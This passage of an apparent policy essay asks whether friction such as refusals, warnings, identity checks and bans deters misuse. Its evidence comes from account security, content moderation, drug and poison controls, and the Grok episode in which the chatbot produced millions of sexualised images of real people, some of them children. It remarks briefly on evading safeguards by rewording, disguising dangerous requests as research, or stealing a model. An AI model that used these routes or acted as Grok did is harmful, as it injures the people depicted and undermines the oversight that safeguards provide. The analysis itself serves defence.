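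This judgement rests on experts' opinions of written plans. Anthropic couldn't test before launch whether the biological designs would work, and it expects models to do worse in practice than on well-defined tests. In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5.5, treating it as able to help with known weapons but not as a substitute for scarce experts. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from November in which no team's research report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, although 13 of the 16 participants in one exercise said they couldn't have finished in the time without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model probably isn't past the threshold, but doubts that such exercises would give advance warning of one that is.

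If AI multiplies everyone's chance of success by the same factor, each trained person adds more risk than each novice, because trained people start with a higher chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 determined novices each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe without AI, and that ten trained people each have a 1 in 100 chance. If AI multiplies everyone's chance by 1.4, the novices add 0.004 expected catastrophes in total and the trained people add 0.04. The novices would add that much only if AI multiplied their chances by five. That is well above 2.6, the top of Hong and colleagues' range, though their range applies to a single laboratory task with 2025 models.

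Trained people are also harder to stop with friction. They need fewer answers, so monitors have fewer chances to notice them. They can correct the model's mistakes, so they lose less when a jailbreak makes its answers worse.

Their questions don't look suspicious either. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors can make dangerous work look like ordinary research, and a malicious microbiologist can do this easily. A classifier strict enough to stop him will also stop many of his colleagues. If the developer checks identities instead, he can give his real name and university address, so the check also has to cover what he wants the model for and what he later does with it. Even that won't stop a state that steals the model. Anthropic thinks a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards,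 though it saw no sign that any state was making this a priority.

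## Experiments with friction in account security and content moderation

Trials with recruited novices measure what people can do with help, but not whether someone with a real motive would keep going after meeting an obstacle. Online services have better evidence on that. They have used identity checks, warnings and bans on people who were already trying to break into accounts, post abuse or buy attacks, and researchers have measured what those people did next. None of those people were using AI systems, and nearly all the harm they were attempting was cumulative.

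### One defence against three kinds of attacker

When a login looks suspicious, Google asks for further proof that the person owns the account, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) used Google's records from February to May 2018 to measure how often these challenges stopped a hijacker. It separated three kinds of attacker. Bots try leaked or guessed passwords on millions of accounts. Phishers trick large numbers of people into typing their passwords into fake login pages. Targeted attackers choose a particular victim. The records covered 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to targeted attackers.

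The table gives the share of challenges that the attacker failed, skipped or abandoned. A dash means there were too few cases to calculate a rate.

| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security key | 100% | 100% | Two attempts, both blocked |
| Prompt on the owner's phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Code from the phone's settings | 100% | 100% | – |
| Code by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
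| Code from an authenticator app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Code to the owner's backup email | 100% | 92% | – |
| Security question | – | 93% | – |
| Date the account was created | – | 91% | 100% |
| Owner's backup email address | 73% | 68% | 79% |
| Owner's phone number | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Place of last login | 100% | 10% | – |
| Code to any email address | – | 61% | – |
| Code to any phone | 100% | 45% | – |

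Text-message codes stopped every bot in the sample, but let through 4% of phishers and 24% of targeted attackers. Phone prompts, which ask the owner to tap "Yes", let through 1% of phishers and 10% of targeted attackers. Doerfler and colleagues suggest that targeted attackers have better tools and can spend more time on each victim. The other percentages for targeted attackers have margins of error of 20 points or more, so the apparent success of questions about backup emails and account creation dates is weak evidence that they work against these attackers.

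Targeted attackers also tried repeatedly. Their 453 challenges involved 214 accounts, or about two per account, and some attackers faced as many as twelve before giving up. If the outcomes of two attempts were independent, a text-message code would stop both only 58% of the time.

The protection also depends on what an attacker has to obtain. Asking for the owner's phone number stopped all the bots but only about a quarter of the phishers, probably because phishers can collect the number on the same fake login page as the password. To get past a phone prompt, an attacker needs the phone itself or has to fool the owner at that moment. The prompt shows the login's location and device type, so the owner may notice something wrong. A text message contains only a code, which the owner may type into the fake page.

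These comparisons don't come from a controlled experiment. Google shows each person the strongest challenge the real owner can probably pass, so people who had registered a phone got phone challenges, and they may have been more careful in other ways. Some bots only check whether a password works and never try to answer the challenge, which partly explains a rate of 100%. But the fall from 96% to 76% for the same text-message code is hard to explain without a difference in the attackers' skill or effort.

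For legitimate users, the main drawback was delay. When Google showed challenges to people on devices or networks it already recognised, only 35% passed the phone prompt and 45% the text-message code, though it let them skip the challenge after five seconds. Across the whole study, over 97% of users got into their accounts within a short time. Google can use such strict checks because an account has one rightful owner, who usually has a phone that the attacker lacks. An AI developer has no comparable test for harmful purpose, since a chemist doing legitimate work and someone planning an attack can both have phones.

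### Warnings that people can ignore

Users can continue past a warning, so testing one gives a rough estimate of how many people will stop when given a reason and a moment's delay. In an Australian trial that ran from November 2017 to April 2019, researchers built a working bodybuilding website and advertised it to young men. The site carried a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, which shows adults who look younger, as a lawful stand-in for child abuse material. CrimeSolutions, a US government service that rates crime-prevention programmes, reviewed the results. Of 100 visitors who clicked on the advert and saw no warning, 73% tried to enter the pornography site. Of 99 who first saw a warning that viewing such material might be illegal in some countries and lead to arrest, 48% tried. With groups this small, the true difference could plausibly be from about 12 to 38 percentage points.

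*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) describes a second trial, with 528 people and a different fake site, which offered free pornography to anyone who uploaded a sexual image of a woman. Sixty percent of those who saw no warning tried to enter, compared with 43% of those warned that sharing sexual images of people who look under 18 is a crime. Adding a nine-second animation, in which a man uploads an image and is arrested, lowered this to 38%. The warnings in the two trials turned away roughly a third of the people who would otherwise have gone on.

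Both trials measured only one click. The researchers recorded nothing that would let them track visitors afterwards, so someone who left and found a similar site five minutes later still counted as deterred. The visitors were also about as casual as misusers can be, since they had clicked on an advert while looking at a bodybuilding site.

People who search for child abuse material have shown a little more intent. From March 2022 to August 2023, British Pornhub users who did so saw a warning that their behaviour was illegal and a chatbot that directed them to a confidential helpline. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that helped develop the chatbot, commissioned the University of Tasmania to evaluate it. IWF's *reThink chatbot evaluation* (2024) explains that searching for any of more than 28,000 banned terms triggers the warning, and reports a statistically significant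 downward trend in these searches during the trial. According to NWG Network, a British child-protection organisation, a single warning was enough to stop the searches in 82% of sessions.

The 82% is less informative than it looks, because nobody knows how many sessions would have contained only one such search anyway. It also counts sessions rather than people, and the same user could return the next day. Searches may have fallen partly because people learned which words to avoid or went to another site. In *reThink Chatbot*, his presentation of the findings, Scanlan says that the effect diminished over time and recommends changing the warning page. Very few people took up the offer of help. Pornhub displayed the chatbot 2.8 million times, and users asked for more information 1,656 times, or about once per 1,700 displays. The evaluators traced 68 helpline callers to the chatbot.

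Twitter ran a much larger randomised trial of an even milder measure. For six weeks in early 2021, its software looked for offensive replies that users were about to post. Half of the 219,052 users in the trial then saw a prompt asking whether they wanted to review the reply, with buttons to post, edit or delete it. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021), written by Twitter employees, reports that users in the prompted group posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the others. They posted about as many replies overall, so the prompt didn't drive them away from conversations.

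After seeing the prompt, people posted 69% of the replies unchanged, edited 22% and cancelled 9%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 became less offensive and three became more so. In another 18, the only change was that asterisks or other characters replaced letters in a swear word. Katsaros and colleagues used software to count offensive replies, and it may have missed some that were disguised this way. If so, the 6.4% is slightly too high.

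The overall effect was also small because the prompt covered only part of the problem. Users in the unprompted group each posted about six offensive replies, but wrote only about two replies that would have triggered the prompt. Twitter never prompted anyone more than twice a day. A system that intervened every time might prevent more offensive replies, although users cancelled 11% of replies at their first prompt and a smaller share at later ones.

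People who went on to receive five or more prompts were about as likely to cancel or edit at the first prompt as people who received only one. Repeated bad behaviour therefore didn't mean that someone would ignore the first prompt. AI developers may learn more about a user's determination from what the user does after a refusal than from the number of harmful requests on the account. For example, someone who sends ten crude requests on ten different days and drops each one when refused is still a casual misuser.

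### Police action against attacks for hire

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a website or home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. Websites called booters sell these attacks to people with little technical skill, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Buyers use them, for example, to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams. Researchers can count many of the attacks by running decoy machines that booters try to use in attacks, so they can follow the whole market for months after an intervention.

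*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) examined several years of these counts. One intervention consisted only of adverts. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency paid Google to show people in Britain who searched for booters a warning that such attacks are illegal. During 2017, attacks on British targets had been growing about 60% as fast as attacks on American ones, with both countries' counts scaled to start at 100. While the adverts ran, growth in Britain stopped and growth in the United States sped up. Attacks on British targets began rising again a few months after the adverts ended.

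Collier and colleagues attribute the effect to new users. Many people in booter communities believed the attacks did little harm and were practically legal, and the adverts reached newcomers before they had picked up this belief. One country's experience is weak evidence, however, since something else may have happened in Britain at the same time. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) say the campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, but that later campaigns in other European countries had mixed and short-lived results.

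Court cases and closures had larger effects that mostly wore off within weeks. The first five rows below come from Collier and colleagues, and the last two from Vu and colleagues.

| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| HackForums, a large hacking forum, closes its booter section (October 2016) | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Sentencing in the case of the booter vDOS (December 2017) | 24% | 3 weeks |
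| Police close Webstresser, then the largest booter (April 2018) | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Sentencing of a creator of the Mirai attack software, and other events (October 2018) | 40% | 8 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and announces three arrests (December 2018) | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seize 49 web addresses (December 2022) | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 more (May 2023) | No significant fall | – |

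Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level, then matched them to events in the news, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Differences between countries make a causal link more believable. After the Webstresser closure, attacks fell in the United States and several European countries but rose by 146% in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, presumably as revenge. Attacks often decline around Christmas, so Vu and colleagues treat their figure for December 2022 as an upper limit.

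Closing the forum had the longest-lasting effect, though it didn't shut down any booters. It removed the place where customers found and compared them. The closest parallel for AI would be closing the forums and channels where people share jailbreaks or advertise services that make fake nudes. This might do more against casual misusers than prosecuting the people who run them. A follow-up by Collier (2021) also found that arresting and sentencing key figures had little lasting effect on the number of attacks.

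Making payment harder had a strong effect on existing customers. After PayPal began closing accounts linked to booters in 2015, vDOS had to rely on Bitcoin. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy used a leaked copy of vDOS's customer database to show that people who had used ordinary payment methods were unlikely to switch. Later analysis, cited by Collier and colleagues, found that 11% of PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin. Bitcoin wasn't hard to get, but many of these customers wouldn't make the extra effort for a $20 subscription.

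The business still survived, and it probably remained profitable until police arrested the operators. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that its monthly income fell from over $42,000 to just over $20,000. It is also unclear from the database how many of the lost customers switched to a different booter.

### Where people went afterwards

Displacement is a move to another target, tool or method when one becomes harder to use. Researchers studying booters could observe some of it. After the FBI closed two of the three largest booters in December 2018, the third ended up with about 60% of the recovering market. Some smaller booters also gained customers, although a sudden rush could make a small service stop working. From March 2019, the attacks that researchers' decoys could detect levelled off, while the booters' own attack counts kept rising. Collier and colleagues think the booters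 had moved to methods the decoys couldn't detect. A developer that counts only the misuse it can detect could similarly mistake a change of method for a fall in misuse.

Vu and colleagues could track visitors as well as attacks because police redirected the seized addresses to a page that the researchers controlled. The December 2022 operation hit 48 booters. About half returned, typically within a day under a new address, but the new addresses attracted 80–90% fewer visits than the old ones. Three-quarters of visitors to the seized sites went to only one of them, and very few hid their location, so most were probably not sophisticated. The number of attacks still recovered in about six weeks. The data don't show whether new booters replaced the old ones, or whether the remaining customers each bought more attacks or changed their methods.

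When police seized booters again in May 2023, all the seized sites came back and attacks didn't fall significantly. Visits to those that had returned after the first operation dropped by 70% but recovered in two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign of a smaller and more committed group of users. The first operation may have already driven away most people who were easy to discourage. But the second operation was much smaller, and two large booters that together reported over half of all attacks survived both, so the comparison isn't a fair test of whether repeated friction stops working.

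*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) examines more closely what happens to the people who stay. It follows two groups from Reddit, a website made up of thousands of discussion groups. Members of both groups set up their own websites after Reddit acted against them. Reddit stopped most users from posting in r/The_Donald, a group of Donald Trump's supporters, in February 2020. It banned r/Incels, a group for men who blamed women or their own looks for their lack of a partner, in November 2017. The study compares the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it.

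| | Trump supporters | Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Users who posted on Reddit in the 120 days before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| Users who posted on the new site in the 120 days after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Fall in daily posts | 55% | 73% |
| Change in the average number of posts per user | Rose | Rose |

Posts per user rose after the move because the less active members stayed behind, even though those who moved posted less than before. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched people who used the same name on Reddit and on the new site, 8,651 in the Trump group and 286 among the incels. These people had been unusually active before the move. Afterwards, a typical one posted about 43% less in the Trump group and 31% less among the incels.

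The content of their posts is more worrying. Among matched Trump supporters who had written at least one toxic post both before and after the move, the share of posts that software rated as toxic rose by about 32%. The share did not change significantly among the incels. The rise may reflect more extreme views, but Horta Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the new site lacked Reddit's moderation, so members may have begun posting things they had previously kept to themselves.

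Whether the move reduced harm depends on the kind of harm. Among all posts that mentioned the Trump group's usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share rated toxic rose by 42% just after the move. If such posts made up the same share of all posts on the new site as on Reddit, a 55% fall in posting would still leave about 36% fewer toxic posts in total. That is a clear improvement if the harm is abuse that people have to read. If the main fear is that one member will become violent, a smaller and angrier group could be worse, but the study can't show whether it was.

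The study followed only the official new site of each group. Some incels moved to another Reddit group, which Reddit later banned too, and others may have gone to sites the researchers didn't track. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also cite earlier work on Reddit's 2015 bans of other groups, which found that users who stayed on Reddit sharply reduced their hate speech. So displacement wasn't total in any of these cases, but nobody has a full count of where people went.

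### Applying the results to AI systems

A refusal by an AI model is firmer than Twitter's prompt, because the user can't click a button to get the answer anyway. It is weaker than a login challenge, because a user may get past it by rewording the request, without obtaining anything. Twitter users did something similar when they put asterisks in their swear words. This weakness is another reason to require something that users can't supply by rewording, such as a verified identity or a payment method in their own name. The PayPal case suggests that a small requirement of this kind can turn away many casual users even if a determined one can meet it.

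Warnings should transfer best to misuse that people don't fully recognise as a crime. A model that refuses a teenager's request for a nude picture of a classmate could add that making or sharing one may be illegal and lead to arrest, which the teenager may not have known or considered. Someone planning to release a pathogen already knows that it is a crime, so a reminder gives him no new reason to stop. It might frighten him if he took it as a sign that the developer was watching, but none of these trials included anyone like him.

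Katsaros and colleagues mention research in which Reddit users were less likely to break the rules again after moderators explained why they had removed a post. An AI developer that explained exactly which part of a request triggered a block would help honest users rephrase, but it would help a determined adversary just as much. A warning that only states what the law says avoids this problem because it reveals nothing about the classifier.

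The people who gave up in these studies had little invested in what they were doing. Targeted attackers on Google accounts had more invested, and they got past text-message codes about a quarter of the time. Discouraging a third of misusers would therefore reduce the number of fake nudes much more than it would reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

Bans may also work differently on AI systems, depending on whether the banned user needs other people to find them. Reddit's restrictions weakened both groups partly because newcomers could no longer come across them while reading something else. A service that sells AI-made fake nudes, like a booter, needs customers to find it, so closing its accounts and hiding it from search results could reduce its business even if it returns under another name. A lone user who wants help with a weapon needs no audience or customers, so a ban can't weaken him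 in this way.

A developer could measure some of this by refusing the same low-level harmful requests from everyone, adding a legal warning for a randomly chosen half of those users, and counting how many in each half reworded the request that day or tried again within three months. Because users have accounts, the developer could follow them for much longer than the single click in the Australian trials. It would still lose track of anyone who opened a new account or switched to another company's model, unless companies agreed to share records of banned users. The experiment also couldn't measure the warning's effect on would-be mass killers, because there are too few of them to compare.

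## Controls on dangerous goods and the movement of crime

Most of the online experiments followed people for weeks or months. Governments have been making harmful acts harder in the physical world for much longer, and official records of deaths, hospital admissions and crimes give some idea of how long the effects lasted.

### Smaller packs of paracetamol

Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is a common painkiller that can cause fatal liver damage in an overdose. In September 1998 the British government limited packs to 32 tablets in pharmacies and 16 in other shops. Interviews with patients had shown that many overdoses were impulsive and involved tablets already in the house, so smaller packs would leave fewer tablets within reach. People in a suicidal crisis have little in common with people who misuse AI, but the law is relevant here because it put a small obstacle in front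 of an intention that often passes quickly.

Hawton, Bergen and colleagues (2013), in *Long term effect of reduced pack sizes of paracetamol on poisoning deaths*, projected the trend in England and Wales from 1993 to September 1998 forward to the end of 2009 and compared it with what happened. They counted suicides and deaths of undetermined intent in which paracetamol was the only drug. There were 17 fewer deaths per quarter than projected, with a plausible range of 9 to 25, or 765 fewer over eleven and a quarter years, a fall of 43%. When they assumed that deaths would not have risen any further, instead of following the earlier trend, the fall was 35%.

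Researchers disagree about how much of this fall the law caused. *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning* (Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed, 2007) had already found a sudden drop in paracetamol deaths in data up to 2004. But deaths involving aspirin and antidepressants had fallen similarly, so the drop might have been part of a general decline in fatal poisonings.

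Buckley and Gunnell (2007), in *Does Restricting Pack Size of Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Reduce Suicides?*, replied that the law also covered aspirin, so a fall in aspirin deaths counts in its favour. This is a strong point. They thought antidepressant deaths had probably fallen because doctors were prescribing newer drugs that are less toxic in overdose, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

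Hawton and colleagues, who included Gunnell, later found that deaths from other drugs had fallen by 25%, but gradually, with no sudden drop when the law took effect. Allowing for that decline hardly changed their estimate. The timing of the drop in paracetamol deaths is less convincing, because manufacturers began changing their packs about nine months before the law. When the analysis starts from January 1998, the sudden drop disappears, although the overall reduction remains. *Legislation Restricting Paracetamol Sales and Patterns of Self-Harm and Death*, by Bateman and Gorman, found no reduction in deaths in Scotland, which had the same law. *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction*, a review of 20 earlier reviews by Steeg, Ledden and colleagues (2025), concludes that pack limits reduced hospital admissions but had mixed effects on deaths. The law probably saved lives in England and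 Wales, though perhaps considerably fewer than 765.

It seems to have done so by reducing the number of tablets people took, not the number of overdoses. Gunnell, Hawton and Bennewith (2013), in *A multicentre programme of clinical and public health research*, report that an Oxford hospital saw an average of 567 non-fatal paracetamol overdoses a year before the law and 602 a year after it. In the uplift model's terms, the number of attempts stayed about the same, but each attempt was less likely to be fatal.

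Gunnell and colleagues also describe interviews with 60 patients who had taken larger overdoses. Half had acted within an hour of first thinking about it, and a quarter within 15 minutes. Of the 58 who answered the question, 52 said they would still have taken an overdose if the packs had been smaller. Seven had considered it for more than a week, and nine had known about the sales limit and got round it. *Self-poisoning with paracetamol in England* (Brand, Bale and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 127 patients, found that 77% had used only tablets that were already at home. Those who had bought tablets for the purpose had a stronger wish to die and took about twice as many. The limit therefore seems to protect people who act on impulse better than those who plan ahead.

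A tighter limit on pack size didn't clearly make overdoses smaller. Irish packs were a quarter smaller than British ones, but overdoses in Ireland were about the same size as in England because Irish patients used more packs. The two groups of patients may have differed in other ways. Enforcement may also matter, since a study in London three years after the law found that 46% of overdose patients had bought amounts the rules were meant to prevent.

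There was little sign that people turned to other methods. After the law, the rate of paracetamol suicides was 0.60 times its earlier level, and the rate for all other methods was 0.98 times its earlier level, according to the systematic review *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates*.

### Chemicals for making methamphetamine

In mid-1995 the US government disrupted the supply of chemicals that illegal laboratories needed to make methamphetamine. Dobkin and Nicosia (2009), in *The War on Drugs*, found that the drug's price then tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially.

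The price returned to its old level within four months, while purity, admissions and arrests took up to 18 months to nearly return to theirs. The price alone therefore overstates how quickly the market recovered, because for a while buyers were paying the old price for a weaker drug. Even so, the control had halved hospital admissions and lost most of its effect within those 18 months.

That may also be close to the best such a control can do. In a passage quoted in *It's hard to change a market*, Dobkin and Nicosia say the operation was possibly the Drug Enforcement Administration's greatest success in disrupting the supply of a major illegal drug. They attribute this success to the small number of suppliers who dominated the market for the chemicals, and doubt it could be repeated with cocaine or heroin, whose sources are more scattered.

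Later controls targeted cold medicines, which small laboratories used as a source of pseudoephedrine. Many states limited over-the-counter sales from 2004, and the federal government followed in 2006. *Oxytocin, a Novel Treatment for Methamphetamine Use Disorder* reports that methamphetamine use and laboratory incidents declined for a few years, but that the share of Americans who had used the drug in the past year then rose by 195% between 2010 and 2018. *Narcotics Anonymous members in recovery from methamphetamine use disorder* describes how imports from Mexico had by then made up for the lost local production. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker studied a stricter rule that required a prescription for these medicines. They concluded that it can reduce the number of small laboratories, but they found no effect on the drug's price and doubted that it would change use much, because production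 could move to other states.

The shortage gave suppliers a reason to get around the controls. When the price triples, anyone who finds a new source of chemicals or a new route across the border earns three times as much from each sale. Many of the customers were addicted and would presumably pay the higher price. Limits on paracetamol pack sizes don't create this incentive, because nobody makes money by helping people exceed them.

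### How often crime moves

Police and city planners have long heard the objection that protecting one street will send burglars to the next. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, tested this objection on 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, such as better locks, lighting or identity checks. They also looked for the opposite effect, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls beyond the places or targets that a measure protects. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* gives the results by type.

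| What might change | Times examined | Signs of displacement | Signs of wider benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

The 26% is the share of examinations in which there was some sign of displacement, however small, not the share of crimes that moved elsewhere. Two reviewers read each evaluation and recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement or with a wider benefit, and one evaluation could supply several of the 572 examinations. Only 13 of the evaluations had enough data to compare the crime that moved to other places with the crime prevented. In those, the amount that moved tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

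Other reviews reached similar conclusions. *Geographical displacement or diffusion of benefit around area based interventions*, an evaluation of a programme for deprived neighbourhoods in England, found almost no displacement around the treated areas and fairly widespread benefits nearby. According to the Center, crime seemed to have moved into 2% of the 383 surrounding zones, while the benefits had spread to 23%. EUCPN's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022), a briefing from a European crime prevention network, also concludes that offenders who lose an easy target often give up.

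The Center explains this partly by what offenders know. Most stay close to familiar places and methods, and a casual shoplifter won't cross town just because his local supermarket has installed better security. Career criminals and people who steal to pay for drugs are more likely to make the effort, but even they need time to learn a new area or skill. Nearby places can also benefit because offenders tend to overestimate how far a new measure extends. AI safeguards could have a similar effect if a user refused by one chatbot assumes that the others will refuse him too.

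The most studied kind of displacement is the least relevant to AI. Nearly half of the 572 examinations dealt with crime moving to another place, usually a nearby one, but a chatbot user doesn't have to travel. Rewording a blocked request is a change of method, which only 49 examinations covered. Switching to another company's model is closer to a change of target, where signs of displacement were more common than signs of wider benefit.

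The reviews may also undercount displacement. The Center warns that offenders may move to areas that supply no data, or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud.

### When added effort keeps working

Four differences between these cases help explain why some controls lasted longer than others.

| | Paracetamol packs | Methamphetamine chemicals | Crime prevention measures |
|---|---|---|---|
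| How long the intent lasts | Often under an hour | Years, for sellers and addicted users | Varies; opportunists give up easily |
| Substitutes | Available, but little sign of switching | Other suppliers and imports | Often nearby, but unfamiliar |
| Profit from getting round the control | None | High, and higher during a shortage | Small for most offenders |
| Spread of workarounds | One person's success helps nobody else | One new supplier serves many users | Mostly slow and local |
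| Result | Deaths lower for 11 years, cause disputed | Most effects gone within 18 months | Displacement usually partial or not seen |

The effects of friction should therefore last longest when intent is brief, substitutes are few, evasion brings little profit and workarounds don't spread. Nobody has tested these conditions separately. The cases differ in many other ways too, so the table can't show how much each condition matters.

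When intent is brief, what people have at hand matters most. Pack limits worked by reducing how much people kept at home, and the nearest equivalent in AI is whatever app is already on a teenager's phone. Strong safeguards on the most popular chatbots and image generators may prevent a lot of impulsive misuse even if less popular ones have none.

Substitutes can cancel much of a control's benefit even when the control works as designed. Steeg and colleagues cite a review of 13 countries that made household gas less toxic. Suicides by gas fell in all of them, but suicides by other methods rose in eight. These findings don't establish how easily a determined person can find a substitute for a guarded AI model.

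Profit works against friction, as the methamphetamine market illustrates. If safeguards make working jailbreaks scarce, their price should rise, and more skilled people will spend time looking for one to sell. A developer can compete by paying for reports of jailbreaks, but it must keep paying as its safeguards improve.

The spread of workarounds is the biggest problem for AI safeguards, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak. Patching jailbreaks quickly is the main way to bring AI closer to the paracetamol case.

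A misuser may meet only some of the conditions. The teenager's intent is brief and he expects no profit, but he may find another app or copy a trick from a friend. Someone planning to release a pathogen isn't looking for profit either, and he has good reason not to share what he learns. But his intent doesn't fade, so friction can't outlast it. Friction can still use up his time or expose him to detection, but the evidence from paracetamol provides very little information about either effect.

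### Why catastrophes don't show up in these studies

Hawton and colleagues could detect a change because their projection implied about 40 deaths per quarter. Suppose instead that a type of catastrophe happens on average once every ten years, and that a new safeguard halves the risk. Over eleven and a quarter years, the chance of seeing no catastrophe would be about 57% with the safeguard and 32% without it. Seeing none would therefore be only weak evidence that the safeguard worked, and seeing two wouldn't prove that it had failed.

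Studies of drug markets have more data, but they describe the typical buyer. Hospital admissions can halve even while the best-connected buyers get the drug as easily as before. A higher price also matters much less to someone who needs to buy only once. Methamphetamine users and suppliers took 18 months to recover, and a delay that long would be useful if a government spent it preparing, for example by stockpiling vaccines against a pathogen that someone might release. But that figure is for a whole market, and a lone plotter might find another supplier within a week or might never find one.

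Displacement studies mostly count offences without weighting them by severity. Suppose a measure leads 99 out of 100 offenders to give up, but the other switches to a crime a thousand times as harmful. The number of offences falls by 99%, but the total harm rises tenfold. If that offender acts in another city, or after the researchers stop counting, the evaluation will show a success with no displacement.

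## What recorded misuse shows about who the misusers are

Records of AI misuse come mainly from outside researchers, who count what users do in public, and from AI companies, which describe some of the people they have banned. The researchers' counts mostly capture casual misuse, while the company reports concentrate on determined adversaries, so it is hard to tell from either how common each kind is.

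### Sexualised images made with Grok

In December 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, let users of the social network X edit photographs by asking its chatbot, Grok. Someone could reply to a stranger's picture with a short request to see her in a bikini, and Grok would post the altered picture in the same thread. Simple requests like this were enough, according to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), so users didn't need a jailbreak.

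*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that making and posting such a picture used to take four steps. A user had to find a tool, upload a photograph of the target, generate the image in private and post it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this with a single reply.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok had made 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and it posted over 4.4 million from that day to January 8, according to *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Ease of use can't explain the whole fourteenfold rise, because the feature was new and Musk had just advertised it to a huge audience. But presumably few of the people requesting these images had been looking the week before for a nudification app, which undresses people in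 photographs.

Estimates of how many images were sexual depend heavily on the definition. Conger and colleagues, writing for the *New York Times*, ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked some by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the 4.4 million, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, classed 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which it scaled up to about three million. The Center included men and children, and it counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. Chance can't explain the gap between the two estimates, because a random sample of 20,000 should be accurate to within about one percentage point. Neither method could establish whether the person in the picture had consented.

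The Center's sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because the sample had so few of these images, sampling error alone gives the estimate a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, gave a much lower estimate of roughly one non-consensual sexualised image per minute on December 31, according to Indicator. The Center's total averages 190 per minute, as calculated in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Copyleaks counted only the stream of images it was watching, on the day the surge began.

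Most of the users seem to have put in very little effort. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) collected 20,000 images that Grok made between December 25 and January 1, and found that 8,500 people had requested them, an average of about 2.4 images each. An AI model judged that 53% of the images showed someone in minimal clothing. The collection was incomplete, so some of these people probably requested more images than it contains.

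Grok's refusals were the safeguard that failed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early January post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". By then victims, journalists and regulators had noticed the images, which were easy to notice because Grok published them. A private image generator might have produced just as many without anyone outside the company knowing.

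### What changed after the restrictions

X restricted the feature in two steps. Around January 8, it limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On January 14, it said it would stop the account from putting real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put people in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The restrictions didn't cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private.

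Fontana and colleagues collected two million public Grok conversations between February 19 and March 27, 2026. About 50,000 contained a Grok image they could analyse. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user appeared to have requested and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human annotator confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the 50,000. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented.

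This 3% and the Center's 65% measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that the restrictions removed 95% of the abuse. The Center counted every sexualised image, while Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request that Grok had fulfilled. They have no earlier data of their own and say they can't tell whether the abuse rose or fell.

Image-making overall seems to have dropped. At least a quarter of the posts mentioning Grok in Bouchaud's sample asked for an image, while only 2.5% of the later conversations produced one. The first figure is for requests and the second is for finished images, so they aren't directly comparable. Charging for the feature would also have put off people who wanted harmless edits.

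The 1,526 confirmed cases came from 839 users. Most had only one case, but 170 repeat users accounted for 56% of the total, and the nine most active accounted for a fifth, or about 34 cases each. Presumably nearly all of these users were subscribers, so having to pay and give X their payment details hadn't stopped them.

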